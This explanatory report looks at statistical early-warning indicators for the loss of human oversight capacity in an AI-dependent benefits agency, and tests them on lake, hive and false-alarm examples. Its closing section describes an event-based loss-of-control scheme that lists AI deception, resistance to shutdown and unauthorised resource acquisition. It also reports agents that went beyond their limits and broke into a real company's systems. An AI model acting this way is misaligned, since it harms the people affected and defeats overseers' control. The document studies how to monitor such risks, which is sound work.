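With 36 months of data, the standard error of the estimated φ is 0.14 when φ is 0.5 and 0.10 when φ is 0.8. The standard error of the difference is 0.18, so a rise of 0.3 is about 1.7 standard errors. The conventional threshold is 1.96, and a real rise of this size would fall short of it about six times in ten. Short records also make estimates of φ slightly too low, and more so when φ is high, which narrows the expected gap between the two estimates to about 0.28. The doubling of the variance is even harder to detect, at roughly 1.2 standard errors.

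To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the agency would need about 97 months in each window, or sixteen years in total. Collecting data more often wouldn't be enough. Weekly figures for the same six years would raise the 1.7 standard errors to 2.0, and daily figures would raise them only to about 2.1, because the number of disturbances and recoveries in six years stays the same. Over sixteen years, the agency would also replace its AI many times, and each replacement could cause a series break.

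Additional warning signs may not appear in time to help, either. *Early Warnings of Regime Shift When the Ecosystem Structure Is Unknown* (Brock and Carpenter, 2012) found in simulations that its indicators generally rose before a transition but became very uncertain close to it.

### Which series fit the method

The calculation works on any list of numbers, but the result indicates resilience only under four assumptions.

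Something must push the series back towards normal. Without such a restoring force, there is no recovery to slow down.

Conditions must also change slowly compared with the speed of recovery. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that tip because conditions change too fast, because random fluctuations push them over, or because of a single large shock. An agency that dismisses half its reviewers in one day would give no gradual warning. Institutions often make sudden changes, such as Anthropic's change of the default in Claude Code.

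Variance is a reliable indicator only if the noise stays the same. If the variance of the noise doubles because claims become more erratic, the variance of the backlog doubles even though φ is unchanged. Checking that the autocorrelation has also risen helps, but longer-lasting disturbances, such as a strike that continues for months, would raise both the variance and the autocorrelation.

Lastly, the series must reflect the part of the institution that is weakening. The five proxies differ greatly in how well they meet these conditions.

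| Series | What returns it to normal | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correction time, measured by the error backlog | Staff clear the extra errors | The backlog also shrinks when staff notice fewer errors |
| Override rate | The supplier fixes a fault, so reviewers have less to override | It depends on the AI's accuracy, which changes with each version |
| Intervention rate | Staff deal with whatever went wrong | Safety stops are too rare for a monthly series |
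| Share with meaningful review | Managers add reviewers or time | Managers choose its level |
| Policy response | Nothing, between one policy change and the next | A few changes a year give too few points |

The share of decisions with meaningful review is a poor basis for a resilience indicator because managers can control it. If they aim for 15% and adjust shifts every month, the share will return to 15% within weeks, no matter how weak the reviewers have become. If they then settle for 10%, the drop reflects that decision rather than a slower recovery.

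The error backlog is the best of the five because its restoring force is the staff's own work. Suppose the repair team can handle 300 errors a month and a faulty update adds 60 to the backlog. If 270 errors normally come in each month, the team can clear 30 of the extra errors a month and needs two months to clear them all. If 290 come in, it needs six months, and if 297 come in, it needs twenty. Above 300, the backlog never returns to normal, so the limit works like a tipping point. The equation fits only roughly because the team clears a fixed number of errors a month, not a fixed share. If a second AI makes most of the repairs, the backlog mainly measures how fast that AI recovers.

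Even here, the agency can more easily estimate the team's limit from busy months and subtract the number of errors coming in. If that leaves room for only three more errors a month, managers can see the danger without sixteen years of fluctuations.

The agency can also measure recovery directly after a large disturbance. Suppose a new law pushes the backlog up by ten times its usual monthly noise. Two months later, 25% of the increase should remain if φ is 0.5, and 64% if φ is 0.8. Comparing one such recovery now with another in six years would separate the two values by about 2.3 standard errors, more than the 1.7 from all 72 months of ordinary fluctuations. Lehnertz uses the term "probing" for causing such disturbances deliberately, and warns that even one meant to be small may itself cause a transition, since nobody knows beforehand what size would do so. Measuring recovery from new laws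 and holiday backlogs is safer because they happen anyway, so the agency doesn't have to add a disturbance of its own.

### Steady decline without a tipping point

The method may miss a loss of steering capacity that involves no tipping point. Suppose the reviewers' hit rate falls by two percentage points a year, from 80% to 60% over a decade, but still recovers from a bad month as quickly as before. Detrending removes the decline, which is the only sign of the loss, and the remaining fluctuations look the same in the tenth year as in the first.

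In Sahoo's model of capacity loss, a deviation from the expected path shrinks each year by the same factor as capacity itself, so φ equals 1 − δD − αU. If the capacity goes unused and the share of decisions made without human deliberation rises from 50% to 100%, the annual φ falls from 0.87 to 0.83. Capacity would then be declining faster, even though a fall in φ usually indicates greater resilience.

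Le Penru and colleagues point out that slowing down can occur without a tipping point, and that some tipping points occur without slowing down. They therefore recommend first establishing whether a system has another stable state to tip into. An AI-dependent institution might plausibly have one. Once the last people who can decide a claim by hand have left, nobody remains to train new ones, so hiring the same number of staff again would not restore the institution's ability to decide claims by hand. This is still a hypothesis, and nobody has demonstrated it with data.

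A steady decline is easier to detect from the level of the series. With 1,200 planted errors a year, the agency would probably take about two years to notice a fall of two points a year.

### How the method has performed

The method has had successes, mostly in lakes. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes an experiment in which researchers gradually increased the number of fish-eating fish in a Wisconsin lake until its food web shifted. Variance and autocorrelation rose as the shift approached. Researchers found from sediment that another lake had flickered between clear and turbid for years before staying turbid. Dakos and colleagues also cite rising autocorrelation before past climate changes, and slower recovery in lasers, chemical reactions and plankton.

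In most of these cases, the researchers already knew that a transition had happened or were causing one themselves. Such studies can show that a signal precedes a transition, but not how often the same signal appears when no transition follows.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the method more severely on long plankton records from nine lakes. They first classified the changes in plant and animal plankton in each lake, and found the pattern of a critical transition in only four of the eighteen cases. Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, one of four lakes where earlier research had reported abrupt shifts, didn't fit the pattern. They then tried the indicators on 44 series that led up to a transition and 242 that didn't. Most indicators did no better than chance. Those that combined several series did slightly better than those that used one, and a machine-learning model built for the purpose did poorly.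 The records had a median length of 17 years, far more than most institutions will have for their AI systems.

Markets are another common candidate for these indicators, though a market can crash after a shock as well as after a gradual loss of stability. Lehnertz lists market crashes among sudden transitions, together with epileptic seizures and blackouts, but that is not evidence that the indicators would give a warning before a crash.

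A study of honey bees is closer to the agency's situation because it relies on a proxy. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) ask separately whether the system can have a tipping point that produces slowing down, whether the available data can reveal it, and whether the signal predicts a collapse.

In their models, a colony shrinks to nothing once the death rate of its foraging bees passes a critical value, and it recovers more slowly before that point, so the answer to the first question was yes. On the second question, simulations of a single year produced no lasting signal that reached statistical significance, however often the researchers sampled. In a simulation of 27 years, signals became detectable after about four years, which is far too late for a colony that can collapse within one or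 two.

For the third question, the researchers used ten real hives in northern Italy. Five had a mite infestation and eventually collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived. Sensors recorded the temperature in each hive, which bees keep near 35 °C in summer. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), where 1 means an indicator separates the two groups perfectly and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

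| Indicator | AUC, daily averages | AUC, readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The plain mean did slightly better than the indicators of slowing down. If each hive supplied one score, an AUC from five hives in each group would have a standard error of about 0.19, so even an AUC of 0.66 could easily be due to chance. Proverbio and colleagues also derived an alarm threshold for the mean. With daily data, it raised an alarm for all five hives that survived and for only three of the five that collapsed. With the more frequent readings, it raised an alarm for all ten. They suggest that a warning some weeks ahead could still help beekeepers, since it might prompt preventive action.

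The proxy, temperature, caused part of the trouble. It sometimes stayed steady while the colony shrank and sometimes fell while the colony was stable or growing. Its fluctuations also lasted longer than the standard model assumes. An agency that uses override rates to track its reviewers' ability would face the same two problems.

### Signals that vanish in complex systems

Even a real tipping point can give almost no warning if the observed series mixes the weakening part of a system with stable parts. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, show this with a model in which the observed variable is a blend of two independent components. One approaches a tipping point, while the other fluctuates steadily. The variance of the blend is

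A/√d + B,

where d is the distance to the tipping point, A depends on how strongly the weakening component shows in the blend, and B is the constant contribution of the stable one.

Suppose an observer raises the alarm when the variance is 50% above its starting value. If she sees only the weakening component, the alarm comes when 44% of the original distance to the tipping point is left. If the stable component contributes as much variance as the weakening one at the start, 25% is left. If it contributes ten times as much, only 2.4% is left. An observer who doesn't know that the two components are mixed will also think the tipping point is further away than it is.

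The same thing could happen in the agency if only its pension team is weakening. If pension errors contribute 100 to the variance of the total backlog and all other errors contribute 1,000, doubling the pension contribution raises the total variance by only 9%. The agency should therefore track each team's backlog separately, although each backlog will contain fewer errors and fluctuate more.

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen also examine inertia and persistent noise. Strong damping can hold the autocorrelation close to 1 from the start, which leaves little room for it to rise. Persistent noise makes the variance climb faster, but analysts then need longer windows to measure it. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen conclude that the absence of a signal is no evidence that a system is far from tipping, so an agency could not use a flat indicator to show that its steering capacity is safe.

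### Attempts to apply it to social institutions

Researchers have proposed resilience measures for social institutions, but there seems to be no validated early-warning indicator for an institution like the agency. Sobkowicz (2026), in *Below the Surface*, asks whether science as an institution could be weakening unseen while the number of papers keeps growing. He finds the available data too fragmentary to tell whether science is approaching a tipping point, and says researchers would still have to build and validate suitable indicators. He also warns that false alarms are frequent and that people change their behaviour when it is measured.

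In *Modeling social resilience*, Schweitzer, Andres and colleagues (2022) raise the more basic objection that the method assumes a system has an equilibrium to return to. They find this hard to justify for teams and other organisations whose members and structure keep changing. They also don't regard every change from the old state as damage. When experienced members leave, newcomers get an opportunity, and the organisation may work differently afterwards without working worse. Their measure combines robustness, the ability to withstand a shock, with adaptivity, the ability to change in response to it. They estimate both from records of how members interact.

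This objection is serious for the agency as a whole, because its rules, staff and software all change. It is weaker for a narrow series such as one team's backlog, which has a normal level for months or years at a time.

### Combining the series into one index

Ministers and journalists would probably prefer one number to five series. Suppose the agency scores each proxy from 0 (no capacity) to 1 (full capacity) and gets 0.9 for four of them and 0.1 for the fifth.

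| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Average | 0.74 |
| Geometric mean (the fifth root of the product) | 0.58 |
| Minimum | 0.10 |
| Product | 0.07 |

Steering requires noticing, deciding and putting decisions into effect, so an average is the wrong way to combine their scores. If the 0.1 means that policy changes hardly ever reach the AI, excellent reviewers don't make up for it, yet the average still makes the agency look fairly healthy.

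Sobkowicz faces a similar choice when borrowing from the mechanics of materials. The analyst can either add up the damage from different causes or multiply the shares that remain intact. Multiplying gives the weakest part more influence. When damage is slight, the two rules give nearly the same result. Five losses of 2% add up to 10%, while multiplying what remains gives a loss of 9.6%. The choice matters only once some part is in serious trouble, which is when people would most need the index.

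The minimum and the product also have weaknesses. The minimum ignores everything except the worst score, so if the other four fell from 0.9 to 0.2, it would stay at 0.1. It also tends to be too low, because it often selects a score that measurement error has pushed down. If all five true scores were 0.9 and each measurement had a standard error of 0.1, the minimum would average about 0.78. The product responds to every change, and it has a clear meaning if the scores are the probabilities that independent links will work, but the agency's scores aren't such probabilities and its proxies aren't independent.

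Some of the five proxies can also substitute for one another. An agency that reviews almost no claims beforehand might score 0.1 for meaningful review, but it could still notice problems well by re-checking a large random sample. A sensible rule would take the highest score among different ways of doing the same job, then the lowest score across the three jobs of noticing problems, deciding what to do and putting the decision into effect. With 0.1 for review, 0.9 for sampling and 0.9 for each of the other two jobs, this rule gives 0.9, whereas taking the minimum of all the scores gives 0.1. Whether sampling can replace review is a judgement call, because sampling doesn't help a claimant who has already been wrongly refused.

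The scoring is just as open to dispute. With a correction time of 60 days, the agency scores 0.5 if it treats 120 days as the worst case and 0.84 if it treats a year as the worst case. It can't score its override rate without knowing the AI's error rate. An agency that publishes an index should therefore print the separate scores beside it, with the lowest first.

### How many warnings would be false

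Suppose a regulator tests 200 benefits agencies for resilience, and 10 of them are losing steering capacity. The test detects 70% of those 10 and gives a false alarm for 15% of the other 190.

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing capacity | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Not losing capacity | 28.5 | 161.5 | 190 |
| Total | 35.5 | 164.5 | 200 |

Only about one warning in five is true. Sound agencies outnumber weakening ones nineteen to one, so even a modest false-alarm rate makes most warnings false. For half the warnings to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 4%.

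These accuracy figures are close to the best that comparing two 36-month windows could achieve. If the regulator issued a warning whenever the estimate of φ rose by more than 0.21, it would detect about 70% of agencies in which φ had risen from 0.5 to 0.8, and wrongly warn about 15% of those in which φ had stayed at 0.5. These rates require every assumption of the method to hold, and the results from lakes and bees suggest that a real test would do worse.

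Repeating the test adds false alarms. If the regulator ran a fresh, independent test every month, 86% of the sound agencies would receive at least one warning within a year. The true figure would be lower because rolling windows overlap, but the regulator should still decide in advance how long a signal must last before anyone acts on it.

A warning that is usually false can still help inspectors decide where to look. If they inspected the 35 or 36 agencies with warnings, they would find seven of the ten that are weakening, compared with about two if they inspected the same number at random. But a warning alone would not justify dismissing a manager or announcing a crisis.

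The regulator could follow each warning with a test using planted errors. If that test detects 90% of weakening agencies and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, about 6.3 true warnings and 1.4 false ones remain, so four in five are true. At 20 hours of reviewing per agency, this takes about 700 hours. But testing all 200 agencies directly would take only 4,000 hours, or less than 1% of one month's reviewing time if every agency is the size of the example. It would also find nine of the ten weakening agencies instead of six, although it would wrongly flag nine or ten sound ones. Because direct testing takes so little of the available time, the statistical test adds little for detecting weak reviewers. It might be more useful for abilities that are hard to test directly, such as carrying out a difficult policy change, but monthly data are scarcest for those abilities.

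### Warning levels based on events

A different approach defines levels of danger by what has already happened. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposes such a scheme. It lists seven kinds of AI behaviour to watch for, including deception, resistance to shutdown and the unauthorised acquisition of resources, and then defines six levels, numbered 0 to 5.

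| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0 | No signs of such behaviour anywhere |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same behaviour |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use that follow a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective and harm at scale |

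The scheme doesn't need an equilibrium, steady noise or sixteen years of data, and a single grave incident can raise the level. Anyone can also understand why it gives a warning, while a rise in φ is much harder to understand.

But the criteria leave a lot to judgement, partly because many are joined by "and/or". The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began in an internal test, which points to Level 1. The agents also operated outside their intended limits and entered a real company's systems, which fits some Level 4 criteria. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level.

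Event-based levels also depend on people noticing and reporting events. If staff become less attentive, they record fewer incidents and the level may stay low. The higher levels also come late. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that by Level 4 the systems may already be widely used, and that AI may act too fast for people to contain it.

The scheme mainly describes how AI systems behave, so it would miss an agency whose AI is obedient but whose staff can no longer give it sensible instructions. The agency could base its own levels on human failures instead. It could set the first level to trigger when staff miss more than half of the planted errors in a quarter, the second when they fail to suspend automatic refusals within an hour during a drill, and the third when they cannot carry out a new law within six months. Any one of these failures would be enough to start an inquiry.
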